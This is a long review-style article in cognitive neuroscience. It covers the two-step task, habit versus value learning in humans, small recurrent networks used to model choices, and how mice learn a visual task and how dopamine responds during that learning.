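The spaceship version allowed a further test because different opening pictures could mean the same thing. A planner could apply what it had learned from one picture to another with the same meaning, while a model-free learner should repeat a rewarded choice mainly when the same picture appeared again. Rewards had similar effects across pictures with the same meaning, which suggests that the remaining effect of reward came from a mistaken understanding of the task.

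Feher da Silva and Hare published the full study in 2020 as *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. In an essay about it, they write that the better instructions removed all evidence of model-free learning, and that people often misunderstand the task. The simulations show that the hybrid model can produce this error. The comparison between groups is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the story groups were small and came from different studies than the groups given the older instructions.

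In *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations*, Luna, Vadillo and Luque (2023) repeated the magic carpet experiment. Better instructions again led to more planning, but people still tended to repeat rewarded choices. This tendency was stronger when each symbol always appeared in the same position, so that people could associate it with a particular movement. Confusion may therefore explain part of the apparent model-free learning, but probably not all of it.

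A planner can also look model-free if it treats the sequence of two choices as a single action. If the sequence ends in a reward, the planner repeats it from the beginning, even if a rare transition led to the reward. Akam and colleagues mention this proposal as the reverse of their own concern, which is that habits can look like planning.

The planner in the hybrid model may also be too simple. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalysed the story experiments and two other data sets. They compared the hybrid with a model in which people choose partly to gain information. This model fitted better in the two data sets that showed more planning, and about equally well in the other two. About half of all participants seemed to value information. Someone who tries an option to learn about it may choose differently from the standard planner without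 relying on habit.

### What people learn before the test

To see how people's strategies develop, Castro Rodrigues et al. gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task without explaining its structure. In the first 300 trials, the volunteers behaved like model-free learners, in that rewards affected their choices but transitions did not. After 900 trials, the fitted models indicated that only about 15% were planning.

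The researchers then explained the task to some of those who were not yet planning. In the next session, 21 of the 41 people who had heard the explanation planned, compared with 1 of the 16 who had not heard it. The comparison group makes it unlikely that extra practice caused the change. Instructions can therefore change strategies quickly, even when long experience has had little effect.

The early model-free pattern is still hard to interpret. People who think that A and B pay out directly could be planning with an oversimplified model of the task, and they would choose just as a model-free learner does. Response times suggest that people did know something about the transitions. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key about 0.40 seconds after a common transition and 0.51 seconds after a rare one. They seem to have learned what usually came next without yet using it to choose.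 Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found a similar gap between what people knew and how they chose by recording their mouse movements.

Early experience can also influence how people choose later. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which trials could begin in different starting states. People whose starting state had alternated more often in the first part planned more in a later test. This makes sense if the different starting states lead to the same places. A planner can then use what it learned from one starting state in another, while a model-free learner has to learn about each separately, so frequent changes make planning more useful. The result suggests that people learn when planning is worthwhile, as well as which actions bring rewards.

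In this case, the later test alone showed that the strategies differed, but only the record of earlier experience could help explain why.

### Why researchers still use the task

The two-step task, unlike a single devaluation test, produces hundreds of choices per person and values that change from trial to trial, which researchers can compare with brain activity. When a person has had clear instructions and little practice, the planning signature is also useful evidence that they take the task's structure into account, although it does not show when or how.

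Researchers still use the two-step task widely. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (2025) draws on five groups of people who completed versions of the task, and *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence* (2025) uses a spaceship version with adolescents. Some researchers have adopted the better instructions. In *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* (2023), participants heard the magic carpet story, took a seven-question quiz and did 25 practice trials.

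Good instructions matter especially when researchers compare patients with other people. Castro Rodrigues et al. also tested 46 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Before the researchers explained the task, this group showed less sign of learning to plan from experience than healthy volunteers did. After the explanation, planning increased by a similar amount in both groups. Someone who saw only the earlier results might have concluded that these patients were less able to plan, when they may have had more trouble working out how the task was set up.

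## Learning from reward: memory and repetition that look like value learning

People can hold recent outcomes in mind or repeat what they did last time, and either can produce choices that look like value learning, which means learning the value of each action from past rewards. In studies of the two-step task, researchers usually assume that someone who is not planning is using value learning. They also assume it in simpler tasks, where there is nothing to plan.

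### The standard account

In the standard account, the learner stores a value Q for each action and updates it after each outcome r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

This is another form of the model-free rule from the two-step task. The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, or how much better or worse the outcome was than the learner expected. If Q is 0.50 and the learning rate α is 0.1, a reward (r = 1) raises Q to 0.55, and no reward (r = 0) lowers it to 0.45.

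The learner then chooses by the softmax rule, which gives action i this probability:

P(i) = exp(βQᵢ) / Σ exp(βQⱼ)

The sum runs over all available actions. A larger β makes choices more consistent. With β = 5, a learner that values two actions at 0.55 and 0.45 chooses the first 62% of the time.

This account has fitted data on tasks ranging from animals learning that a signal predicts food to people choosing between slot machines. One reason is that the rule gives the most weight to recent outcomes. With α = 0.1, the latest outcome of an action contributes 10% of its value, the one before that 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. Many other processes also depend mostly on recent outcomes, so the rule approximates them well. Another reason is that α can be adjusted to fit different processes. If α is 1, the value of an action is its last outcome, which is all that someone who remembers only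 the last trial would use.

The account also appealed to neuroscientists because the activity of dopamine neurons resembles a reward prediction error. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) describes newer evidence that dopamine drives learning through this error, not simply by making the reward seem more valuable.

### Two to six pictures

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) asked how much value learning remains in people's choices after allowing for working memory, the ability to hold a few things in mind for a short time. The analysis covered seven datasets with 594 people in all, including children as young as eight and patients with schizophrenia.

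In each block of the task, a person sees between two and six different pictures, such as a cat, a cow and an elephant, one at a time in mixed order. For each picture they press one of three keys and then find out whether they were right. Each picture appears 10 to 15 times, and its correct key stays the same throughout the block.

Someone with two pictures to learn can keep both answers in mind. With six, there are more answers to remember and more trials before each picture returns. This should not slow value learning, which updates the values for each picture separately. So if people need more presentations of each picture when there are six, working memory must have been helping them when there were fewer. People did need more presentations with six pictures, improving gradually, while they were close to perfect with two or three.

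Collins and Michael Frank introduced this task in 2012 and explained the results as a mixture of working memory and value learning. In the version of the model that Collins used as a starting point, working memory stores a correct answer at once but soon loses it. Its weight in each choice depends on the number of pictures, n, and the person's capacity, K:

weight of working memory = ρ × min(1, K/n)

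Here ρ is the weight of working memory when there are few pictures. If ρ is 0.9 and K is 3, working memory has a weight of 90% with two or three pictures and 45% with six. A slower process has the remaining weight. Until 2025, Collins took that process to be value learning.

### Making the same error again

With three keys, each picture has two wrong keys. For each error, Collins counted how often the person had already pressed that wrong key for that picture, and how often they had pressed the other wrong key. People who learn from their errors should avoid the wrong key they have pressed more often, so a new error should usually be on the wrong key they have pressed less often.

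With few pictures, people tended to avoid their earlier errors. This tendency weakened as the number of pictures grew, and in four of the five datasets that included blocks of six pictures, it seemed to disappear in those blocks. In two datasets, the errors people made late in large blocks were more likely to be ones they had made before. More random key presses alone cannot explain this pattern, because enough randomness to produce it would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

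Collins therefore considered a habit-like process, which strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key, whatever the outcome:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

Starting from a strength of 0.50, with a rate of 0.1, one key press has these effects:

| Outcome | Value learning | Habit-like process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Error | 0.45 | 0.55 |

(In the model that Collins eventually preferred, the step after an error can be smaller, but it still goes up.)

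Collins also tested the simpler idea that the slow process learns from correct answers and ignores errors, which would leave the strength at 0.50. This did not explain the results, because working memory still has some influence with six pictures and steers people away from errors they have just made. For people to stop avoiding their errors, something has to push them towards repeating them, as the habit-like process does.

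### How a habit can find the right answer

On its own, the habit-like process can't learn which key is correct, because pressing a key makes it more likely to be pressed again, whether or not that key is correct. With three keys, the process would be right about a third of the time.

It does much better alongside working memory. Suppose that, with the help of working memory, a person presses the correct key on 7 of the first 10 presentations of a picture, one wrong key twice and the other once. If every strength starts at one-third and α is 0.1, the two slow processes end up here:

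| Key | Times pressed | Value learning | Habit-like process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| First wrong key | 2 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Second wrong key | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Both processes now favour the correct key. The habit-like process does so without using the outcomes, because working memory has used them and led the person to practise that key most. The two processes rank the wrong keys in opposite orders, so the person's errors can distinguish them. By the end of the block, the person is nearly always right, so there are few errors to examine.

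Many experiments on value learning offer only two options, so only one wrong choice is possible and researchers cannot compare different errors. Collins simulated such a task, with 50 choices between two options that were rewarded at different rates. The habit-like process alone performed at chance, however much better one option was. When a simple memory of each option's last outcome was given half the weight in the choices, the habit-like process developed preferences much like those of a value learner. Researchers who fitted a value-learning model to such choices could easily conclude that the habit-like process was tracking reward.

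### How well the habit model did

In all six datasets with truthful feedback, the model combining working memory and habit had the best average AIC and was the best model for the largest share of people. It had seven free parameters and its main alternatives had six or seven, so the penalty for complexity made little difference. A model recovery test showed that the analysis could distinguish between the main candidates.

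Collins also fitted a model in which the slow process can count an error as anything from 0, as in value learning, to 1, as in the habit-like process. For most people the best-fitting value was high. Collins then tried to make value learning explain the errors by adding forgetting, a preference for particular keys, or a working memory that switches off completely when there are too many pictures. None of these changes reproduced the pattern of errors.

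When feedback is always truthful, people can learn the right response to a picture from a single correct answer, so they have little reason to average over many outcomes. Collins therefore also analysed 34 people who sometimes got misleading feedback. Feedback was accurate 92% of the time in some blocks and 77% in others, and each block had three or six pictures. Working memory plus habit again gave the best fit.

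This replication is less decisive than it sounds. People in this version might keep a guess in mind over several trials, so Collins let the working-memory part of the model average over outcomes. That part used the same kind of rule as value learning, with added forgetting and more weight in the smaller blocks. Collins argues that a process with such limited capacity is not value learning in the usual sense, but a defender of value learning could reply that the model still contains it under another name.

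There are other reasons for caution. A model with all three processes also reproduced the pattern of errors, although adding value learning did not improve the fit. So people may learn values in this task without relying on them much. They might also repeat an error because they misremember it as correct, which would be a failure of memory rather than a habit. All seven datasets also come from versions of one task.

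### Evidence that people do learn values

A later study co-authored by Frank, *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (Bera, Fengler and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of task and reached a different conclusion, although it is not a direct reply to Collins. The researchers recorded response times as well as choices, mainly from 87 healthy people and 67 with schizophrenia. After the learning blocks, people saw pairs of pictures from different blocks and had to choose the one that had brought more reward. They got no feedback, and too much time had passed for working memory to help.

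The researchers fitted their models to the learning blocks alone and used the resulting values to predict the later test. When they fitted choices and response times together, the predicted accuracy for healthy people was about 2 percentage points too low. When they fitted only choices, it was about 5 points too high, because the model had overestimated how fast people learn values. The better estimate of the learning rate was only 0.0073, but when the researchers set it to zero, simulated learners no longer matched people's accuracy or response times.

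Setting the rate to zero removes the slow process, and the model has no habit-like process to take its place. This comparison therefore does not show that value learning explains the data better than habit does. The later test is harder to explain by habit because people chose between pictures rather than keys. But people might still have used habit as a clue, since a picture with one well-practised key had probably brought more reward. Researchers could compare the two explanations by fitting each to the learning blocks and checking how well it predicts choices in the test.

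Such tests have given mixed results. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems* (2025) reports that models in which working memory and value learning operate independently could not reproduce people's performance in a later test. The two systems are also independent in Bera and colleagues' model, but it did predict that performance.

In the first experiment in *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026), 504 people chose between two colours on each trial to win coins. The colours appeared on the left or right at random, and everyone had to pass a quiz showing they understood that the side did not matter. Yet when both colours were different from those on the previous trial, people were still about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side again if it had just brought a reward.

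A process that ignores outcomes can't produce this difference, because it strengthens the chosen side equally after a win and a loss. The effect persisted in 158 people who practised on three consecutive days, and it also appeared in a reanalysis of the people who heard the magic carpet and spaceship stories. It may reflect a brief memory of the last outcome instead of a value built up over many trials. However, it was stronger in people with a smaller working-memory capacity, so they probably weren't deliberately keeping the last outcome in mind.

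Studies of the brain also leave room for both processes. Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding* describes an experiment on mice in which dopamine release in the tail of the striatum depended on movement, not reward. The signal shrank as the mice's actions became more predictable, as the term 1 − H does in the habit-like rule. Some researchers now include both processes in one model, as in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026), which makes no claim about the brain mechanism behind the value-learning part.

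### Do people learn more from gains than from losses?

Repetition can also distort conclusions about how people learn values. Many studies have fitted models with two learning rates, one for outcomes better than expected and one for outcomes worse than expected. They often find a higher rate for good outcomes, which suggests that people pay more attention to good news. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) point out that this difference can be a statistical artefact if the model ignores people's tendency to repeat their choices.

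Suppose an invented learner has a learning rate of 0.1 for gains and losses alike, but also adds 0.03 to its preference for whatever it has just chosen. Its preference for an option starts at 0.50:

| Outcome | Change from value learning | Change from repetition | New preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.58 |
| No reward | −0.05 | +0.03 | 0.48 |

If a model leaves out repetition, learning alone has to account for a rise of 0.08 and a fall of 0.02. Learning rates of 0.16 for gains and 0.04 for losses fit both changes exactly, so the learner appears to learn four times as fast from gains as from losses.

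A stronger tendency to repeat would be easier to recognise. If the learner added 0.06 for repetition, its preference would rise to 0.51 even after no reward, which no learning rate between 0 and 1 can produce. With weaker repetition, researchers need longer records to see whether making a choice raises the chance of making it again later, regardless of its outcome. Sugawara and Katahira recommend a hybrid model that includes both unequal learning rates and repetition. In simulations, they could use it to identify which process had produced the choices.

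The distinction affects how researchers explain everyday behaviour. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* (2022) examines why people keep pursuing someone who rarely responds well. They may discount the rejections, or they may tend to repeat their choices. The researchers fitted a model of each explanation and a hybrid of the two, and concluded that repetition was responsible for the pursuit.

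### Letting the model make its own choices

Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin argued in *The importance of falsification in computational cognitive modeling* (2017) that researchers should simulate each fitted model and check whether it produces the behaviour they want to explain, as well as comparing how well the models fit. If a model can't produce that behaviour, they should reject it, even if it fits better than its rivals.

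Fitting and simulation can give different results because a model being fitted usually predicts each choice from the person's actual earlier choices, whereas a simulated model has to learn from its own. The habit-like process alone could therefore predict a good learner's choices fairly well, since that person would keep pressing the correct keys and so strengthen the right links. In simulation, the same process performs at chance.

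Collins used the fitted models to simulate 20 learners for each participant. The models with value learning produced realistic learning curves, including slower learning with more pictures. But with six pictures, their simulated learners kept avoiding earlier errors, while the real participants did not. Only a model with the habit-like process reproduced both patterns. Researchers who checked only the learning curves would have had no reason to reject value learning.

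Simulating behaviour does not always identify a single best model. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) compares 13 models of how mice choose between options whose rewards change. Five fitted about equally well and generated behaviour similar to that of the mice. All five included some tendency to repeat choices, so the data supported that feature but did not show which of the five models was right.

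### Networks with fewer assumptions

Some researchers now look beyond the models they have thought of by training a recurrent neural network to predict a person's next choice, not to earn rewards. The network carries a set of numbers from one trial to the next and learns from the data how to update them. If it predicts new choices much better than the best hand-built model, the hand-built model is missing something.

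Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used such networks to find out which part of the standard account was at fault. In their task, 862 people chose repeatedly between four options that each paid between 1 and 100 points, and the payments drifted over time. The researchers began with the best value-learning model they could build, which included forgetting and repetition. They then replaced parts of it with small networks and tested each version on people it had not been trained on:

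| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Best hand-built value learning | 60.6% |
| Same structure, but networks learn the update rules | 60.8% |
| Updates can also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
| Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | 68.3% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model in the second row could have learned almost any rule for combining an old value with a new reward, but it learned one very close to the standard rule and predicted no better. So the rule was not the main problem. A single value for each option leaves out too much of the past, and the model with separate memories did as well as the unrestricted network.

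In simulations, the simpler models failed to reproduce some of people's habits. Suppose two people have each chosen the same option twice in a row. One got 40 points and then 60, and the other got 80 and then 60. A value learner keeps something like a running average, so it is more likely to stay with the option after 80 and 60. People were more likely to stay after 40 and 60, as if they expected the improvement to continue. They also tended to try all four options in turn and to stay with one option for long stretches. The model with separate memories came closest to reproducing all of these habits.

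In that model, larger rewards still lead to higher values, but not through a prediction error. Its memory of past rewards determines how strongly it reacts to each new one. This memory also predicted how quickly people responded, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices. The result is compatible with Collins, who also found that memory responds to reward, but it does not support a slow process that ignores reward, because the task was not designed to separate slow learning from working memory.

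Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to everyone, so a network with a good memory could predict a person's later choices better by using their early choices to identify what sort of player they are. Further analyses suggested that this does not explain the main results, but the researchers accept that it may have contributed.

### Very small networks

A large network may predict choices well without revealing how people make them. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) therefore used networks small enough to plot what each one does. A network with one unit carries a single number from trial to trial. Networks with one to four units outperformed more than 30 existing models at predicting the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice. Networks with 5 to 20 units worked best on the human tasks, which were more complex.

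The researchers plotted how much a one-unit network's preference between two options changes after each outcome, depending on how strong the preference already is. For a monkey whose options sometimes swapped chances of reward, the plot looked more like value learning than like reasoning about hidden states. For example, after an unrewarded choice the monkey moved towards indifference rather than treating the failure as evidence for the other option. But the learning rate varied with the strength of the preference, which none of the existing models allowed for.

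The same method gave a different result for a larger network that Ji-An and colleagues trained to earn rewards in a two-step task. The changes in its preferences looked more like those of a learner that infers a hidden state than those of a planner. Earlier researchers had taken the behaviour of such networks as evidence of planning, but Akam and colleagues had warned that other strategies, including this one, could pass for planning.

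These networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal before they began to predict better than the existing models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this number to about 350 in one task by first training a large network on all the animals and then training a small one to imitate its predictions for a single animal.

### Whether the strategies are unique

The strategies Ji-An and colleagues describe are probably not accidents of training. Networks trained on different parts of an animal's data made consistent predictions. The researchers also simulated learners whose rules they knew. Small networks predicted these learners' choices as well as the true model did, and the best network had as many units as the true model had changing quantities.

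This does not mean that the network stores information the way the animal does. Chance and Odds, the invented learners that store a probability and the corresponding odds, would produce exactly the same plot, because the plot describes how preferences change and theirs change by the same amount after every outcome. With more than one unit, the description also depends on the network's design, because the type of unit limits which patterns a small network can produce.

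A pattern in a network can still suggest a simple model to test. In a two-unit network trained on one monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option instead of zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to an ordinary value-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network. But with only two options, drifting towards the other option's value looks much the same as drifting towards the average of both. An experiment with a third option could distinguish the two.

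## Mice learning a visual task: different routes to the same accuracy

Studies of how animals learn from reward often begin after the animals have learned the task, so they capture only small adjustments. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, followed mice for weeks from their first day of training. Mice that ended up about equally accurate had learned to use different information.

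Each mouse faced a screen, with its head held in place and its front paws on a small steering wheel. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right, and the mouse got a drop of water if it turned the wheel so that the pattern moved to the centre. On some trials the screen stayed blank, and the mouse got water at random half the time, whichever way it turned the wheel.

Trainers usually start with easy trials and make them harder. Liebana and colleagues kept the same rules and patterns throughout, so changes in a mouse's behaviour could not come from changes in the task. Of the 40 mice, 30 reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials. The other ten had not learned the task after more than 4,300 trials.

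### Using one side or both

A mouse can learn a response to each pattern, answering "left" when the pattern is on the left and "right" when it is on the right. Liebana and colleagues call such mice balanced. Because only one pattern appears at a time, a mouse can also answer correctly with a one-sided strategy, which uses only one of the two patterns. A right-associating mouse answers "right" when it sees a pattern on the right and "left" otherwise, so it is correct when the pattern is on the left even though it doesn't use that pattern. A left-associating mouse does the reverse.

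Here are three invented mice that use these strategies and make some mistakes:

| | Balanced | Right-associating | Left-associating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers "right" to a pattern on the left | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Answers "right" to a blank screen | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Answers "right" to a pattern on the right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy when there is a pattern | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The three mice are equally accurate and give the same answers to each pattern. They also earn the same amount of water, because every answer to a blank screen has the same chance of a reward. Only their answers to the blank screen differ. Blank trials therefore work as a probe test, like starting a rat from the opposite arm of a maze. The mouse has seen blank trials since its first day, which is an advantage because they are unlikely to surprise it into changing its strategy.

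Researchers can see the difference in a psychometric curve, which here plots how often the mouse answers "right" against the contrast of the pattern. Patterns on the left go on the left half of the graph, blank trials in the middle and patterns on the right on the right half. A balanced mouse's curve rises across both halves. A right-associating mouse's curve rises only on the right half and is flat on the left, because the mouse treats a pattern on the left like a blank screen.

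The real mice ranged continuously from one extreme to the other, and Liebana and colleagues grouped them mainly to show the trends. Averaging all the mice would have been misleading, because equal numbers of left- and right-associating mice would look balanced on average.

A single mouse that was right-associating for half of a session and left-associating for the other half would also have exactly the same curve for the session as the balanced mouse in the table. Liebana and colleagues measured strategies over hundreds of trials, and they accept that mice may switch faster. Researchers can look for such switches using models that divide behaviour into hidden states. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* fitted a model of this kind to more than 100 mice learning to detect patterns. Most mice went through three stages, and new behaviour often appeared at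 the start of a session.

Poor vision on one side would also produce a one-sided curve, but it is unlikely to be the original cause, because in the first days the mice's pupil and licking responses were similar for patterns on both sides.

### How the strategies began

At first, the mice ignored the position of the pattern. Many came to favour one answer, and this bias usually grew over the first days while their responses got faster. They then began to respond faster to a pattern than to a blank screen, although their accuracy was still at chance. They had therefore learned something that did not yet show in their answers, like the people in the two-step task who knew which transitions were rare before they used that knowledge to choose. The mice's answers began to depend on the pattern's position only after this.

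The early bias predicted the later strategy. Mice that favoured "right" between days 4 and 8 tended to become right-associating, and those that favoured "left" tended to become left-associating. In *Long-term learning trajectories* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), Liebana says that the first four or five days were enough to predict behaviour about 20 days later.

The bias also reversed in the more one-sided mice. A mouse that had favoured "right" in the first week ended up answering "left" to a blank screen. Someone who saw only this mouse's final psychometric curve could correctly identify its strategy, but might well conclude that it had always preferred "left". We need the earlier record to find out where the strategy came from, or to predict it.

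Liebana and colleagues compared models of the mice's choices in the first five days to find the source of the bias. It seemed to come from both a fixed preference, perhaps similar to handedness, and luck, because some mice happened to get more rewards for one answer. None of the models included a tendency to repeat choices regardless of outcome. As Sugawara and Katahira found with people, such a tendency can distort estimates of how much a learner responds to reward, so the role of luck is less certain than that of the fixed preference.

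### What dopamine responded to

In 20 mice, Liebana and colleagues measured dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region important for learning decisions like these. At first, dopamine rose when the mouse was rewarded but not when a pattern appeared. As the mouse learned, the response to the pattern grew and the response to the reward shrank, as expected if dopamine signals a reward prediction error.

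In one-sided mice, however, this happened only for the pattern they used. When a right-associating mouse saw a pattern on the left, its dopamine hardly changed. If it then answered correctly, the reward produced a large dopamine response, as an unexpected reward would. This was true even on days when the mouse was about equally accurate on both sides.

Suppose a right-associating mouse is correct 80% of the time on each side, and count a reward as 1. If the mouse predicted rewards from everything it had learned, it would expect 0.8 on both sides, and a reward would produce an error of 0.2. If it predicted rewards only from the patterns, it would expect 0.8 after a pattern on the right but 0 after one on the left. A reward would then produce an error of 0.2 on the right and 1 on the left, which is closer to what the recordings show. Liebana and colleagues conclude that dopamine in this region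 signals a partial prediction error, based only on the patterns the mouse uses.

These measurements are good evidence that one-sided and balanced mice differ internally as well as in their answers to a blank screen. The dopamine responses to patterns also appeared early, when the mice had begun to answer faster on seeing a pattern but the pattern did not yet affect which answer they gave.

### Switching dopamine off and on

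In five mice with genetically modified dopamine neurons, Liebana and colleagues then used light to suppress dopamine release in the dorsolateral striatum at random moments throughout training. These mice stayed at about 50% accuracy after thousands of trials. The treatment seems to have prevented them from learning what the patterns meant. It had not simply made them unable or unwilling to do the task, because they still developed a bias, got faster and completed a normal number of trials. The group was small, though, and Liebana and colleagues compared it with the mice from the main experiment, not with mice that had received the same light without its effect on dopamine.

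In another experiment, the researchers triggered dopamine release just after trained one-sided mice made a mistake. If dopamine is a teaching signal, one that changes what the animal has learned, this should make the mouse more likely to repeat the mistake. It did, but only for the pattern the mouse used. When the mice instead got water after a mistake, they also changed their answers to blank screens and, most of all, to the pattern they did not use.

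So extra dopamine in this region seems to change only what the mouse has learned about the patterns it uses, while a reward also changes what the mouse does when it sees nothing useful.

### A model with two layers of learning

To explain these results, Liebana and colleagues built a small neural network with three inputs. Two signal a pattern on the left or right. The third is always on and represents everything that stays the same across trials, such as the sound that signals that the mouse can start. The network estimates the value of answering "left" and "right", and usually chooses the answer with the higher value.

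Every input has to pass through two layers of connections. If the connections for one input and one answer have strengths a and b, that input adds a × b to the value of the answer. After each trial on which the input is on and the network gives that answer, both connections change:

a ← a + αbδ and b ← b + αaδ

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the prediction error. Each change depends on the strength of the other connection, so when both are weak, learning is slow. In a shallow model, which has only one layer that learns, the value simply rises by αδ. With α = 0.1, a reward of 1 and a equal to b, a single rewarded trial has these effects:

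| Value before the trial | Rise with one layer | Rise with two layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.039 |
| 0.81 | 0.019 | 0.031 |

The shallow learner improves fastest at the beginning. The deep learner, which has two layers, hardly improves at first and then speeds up, as the mice did.

In the full model, the first-layer connection starts at about 1 for the constant input and 0.05 for each pattern. The network therefore begins by learning a general preference for one answer. Suppose it learns to answer "right" on 80% of trials. In 100 trials with a pattern, 50 on each side, it is then rewarded 40 times for answering "right" to a pattern on the right, but only 10 times for answering "left" to a pattern on the left. It learns about the pattern on the right first because more of those trials are rewarded.

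The bias then reverses. When a pattern appears on the right, the pattern and the constant input together now predict too much reward for answering "right". The resulting negative errors weaken the link between the constant input and "right". The network starts to answer "left" more often when there is nothing on the right, and it gets a reward whenever there is a pattern on the left, so the constant input becomes linked to "left". The network is now right-associating, and its connections for the pattern on the left are still too weak to grow quickly.

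The model has three teaching signals. Connections in the first layer learn from the total prediction error. In the second layer, the connections for the patterns learn from an error based on the patterns alone, and those for the constant input learn from an error based on that input alone. The error based on the patterns corresponds to the dopamine that Liebana and colleagues recorded.

### Saddle points

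The slow periods occur near what mathematicians call saddle points. At a saddle point the connections stop changing on average, although the network could still do better. With one input and a reward of 1, the prediction error is 1 − ab. If a and b are both 0, neither can change, because each change is multiplied by the other connection. The squared error is 1. If we raise both connections to 0.1, it falls to 0.98, and learning can continue from there. If we set one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1, it rises to 1.02. (The mouse model did not allow negative connections.)

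A mountain pass has a similar shape. It is the lowest point on the ridge between two peaks but the highest point on the path between two valleys. A ball rolling down towards the pass slows where the ground levels out, then speeds up again as it rolls into the next valley.

The model goes through a series of these points. Near the first it has learned nothing, and near the next it has only a bias. A network with a strong bias then approaches other points, including one where it uses only one pattern, while a network with little bias can learn about both patterns together. Simulated mice that failed to learn stayed near the early points, where they had a bias but did not use the patterns, much like the ten real mice that failed.

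Learning therefore slows at the one-sided strategy but does not stop there, because the connections that predict rewards best use both patterns. If the model is right, one-sided mice should start to use both sides with enough training.

### How much the results rule out

Liebana and colleagues made a shallow version of the model by preventing its first layer from learning. The simulated mice all became roughly balanced, and their accuracy rose without the long initial period at 50%. Each pattern's value grew in proportion to the remaining error, so a neglected pattern soon caught up. A mathematical analysis showed that this model has no saddle point with a one-sided strategy. Changing the parameter values would not create one, so this result is more convincing than a poor fit would be.

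However, the results do not show that the mice have two layers. A single value can behave almost the same way if its learning rate is 2αv, where v is the current value. If v is 0.25, for example, a reward raises it by 0.0375, compared with 0.039 in the table. The mice's behaviour is good evidence that associations form slowly at first and then speed up, but a mind with one layer and a changing learning rate could also learn this way.

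Two layers are also not enough to reproduce the results. When Liebana and colleagues connected every input to every unit in the middle of the network, the model failed to do so. It worked when only the two patterns shared connections, but that version produced only balanced mice when the researchers also allowed negative connections. The explanation therefore depends on assumptions about wiring as well as depth.

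The close match between the simulated and real mice is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The researchers fitted the starting connections to the average trajectories of the three groups, then chose by hand how much to vary them so that the simulated mice would differ from one another about as much as the real ones did. The match in diversity therefore doesn't test the model.

A deep network with a single teaching signal reproduced the learning trajectories too. Liebana and colleagues write that neither the behaviour nor the dopamine recordings could distinguish the two versions. Only the version with several signals could explain why triggering dopamine had different effects from giving water. Weeks of learning data and brain recordings from each animal were not enough to identify the learning rule without an experiment that interfered with learning.

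To match the size of the effects, the researchers still had to multiply that version's learning rate by 1,000 on trials with simulated extra dopamine and by 5 on trials with extra water. The model explains which answers changed better than how much they changed. It also needs teaching signals that the recordings did not reveal. Liebana and colleagues suggest that other brain regions may carry these signals, and Kim, Kim and Kim (2025) note in *Dopamine as a teaching signal* that other regions with a rich supply of dopamine remain to be explored.

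### Differences before training

An earlier study found a possible cause of individual differences that was present before the first reward. In *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) trained 22 mice on a similar task. They too kept the rules the same from the first session, and many of their mice learned more about one side than the other.

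Before training, the researchers showed 18 of the mice about 250 patterns while the wheel was locked and no water was given. They measured the activity of the endings of dopamine neurons in three regions. In one, the dorsomedial striatum, the endings responded to patterns on the side opposite the recording, and more strongly when the contrast was higher. The responses did not fade over the first 25 presentations, so they probably did not reflect novelty.

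Mice with stronger responses later relied more on patterns on that side. The responses did not predict how much the mice used patterns on the other side, or how biased the mice were. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues suggest that such signals give an animal a head start in learning about some features of a task.

They also used light to activate these neurons' endings in six mice whenever a pattern appeared on one side. Compared with seven control mice, these mice became more accurate on that side relative to the other. This suggests that the signals affect learning, but a growing habit of choosing that side would have a similar effect, since it raises accuracy on one side and lowers it on the other. Liebana and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the same brain region when patterns appeared, and their mice did develop such a bias.

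The two studies disagree about whether the early responses exist. Liebana and colleagues also recorded from the dorsomedial striatum, but saw no response to patterns in the first days. They suggest their patterns may not have stood out enough. Their strongest patterns had 50% contrast, whereas Pan-Vazquez and colleagues used contrasts up to 100%. The methods also differed, with one group measuring dopamine release and the other measuring the activity of the neurons that release it.

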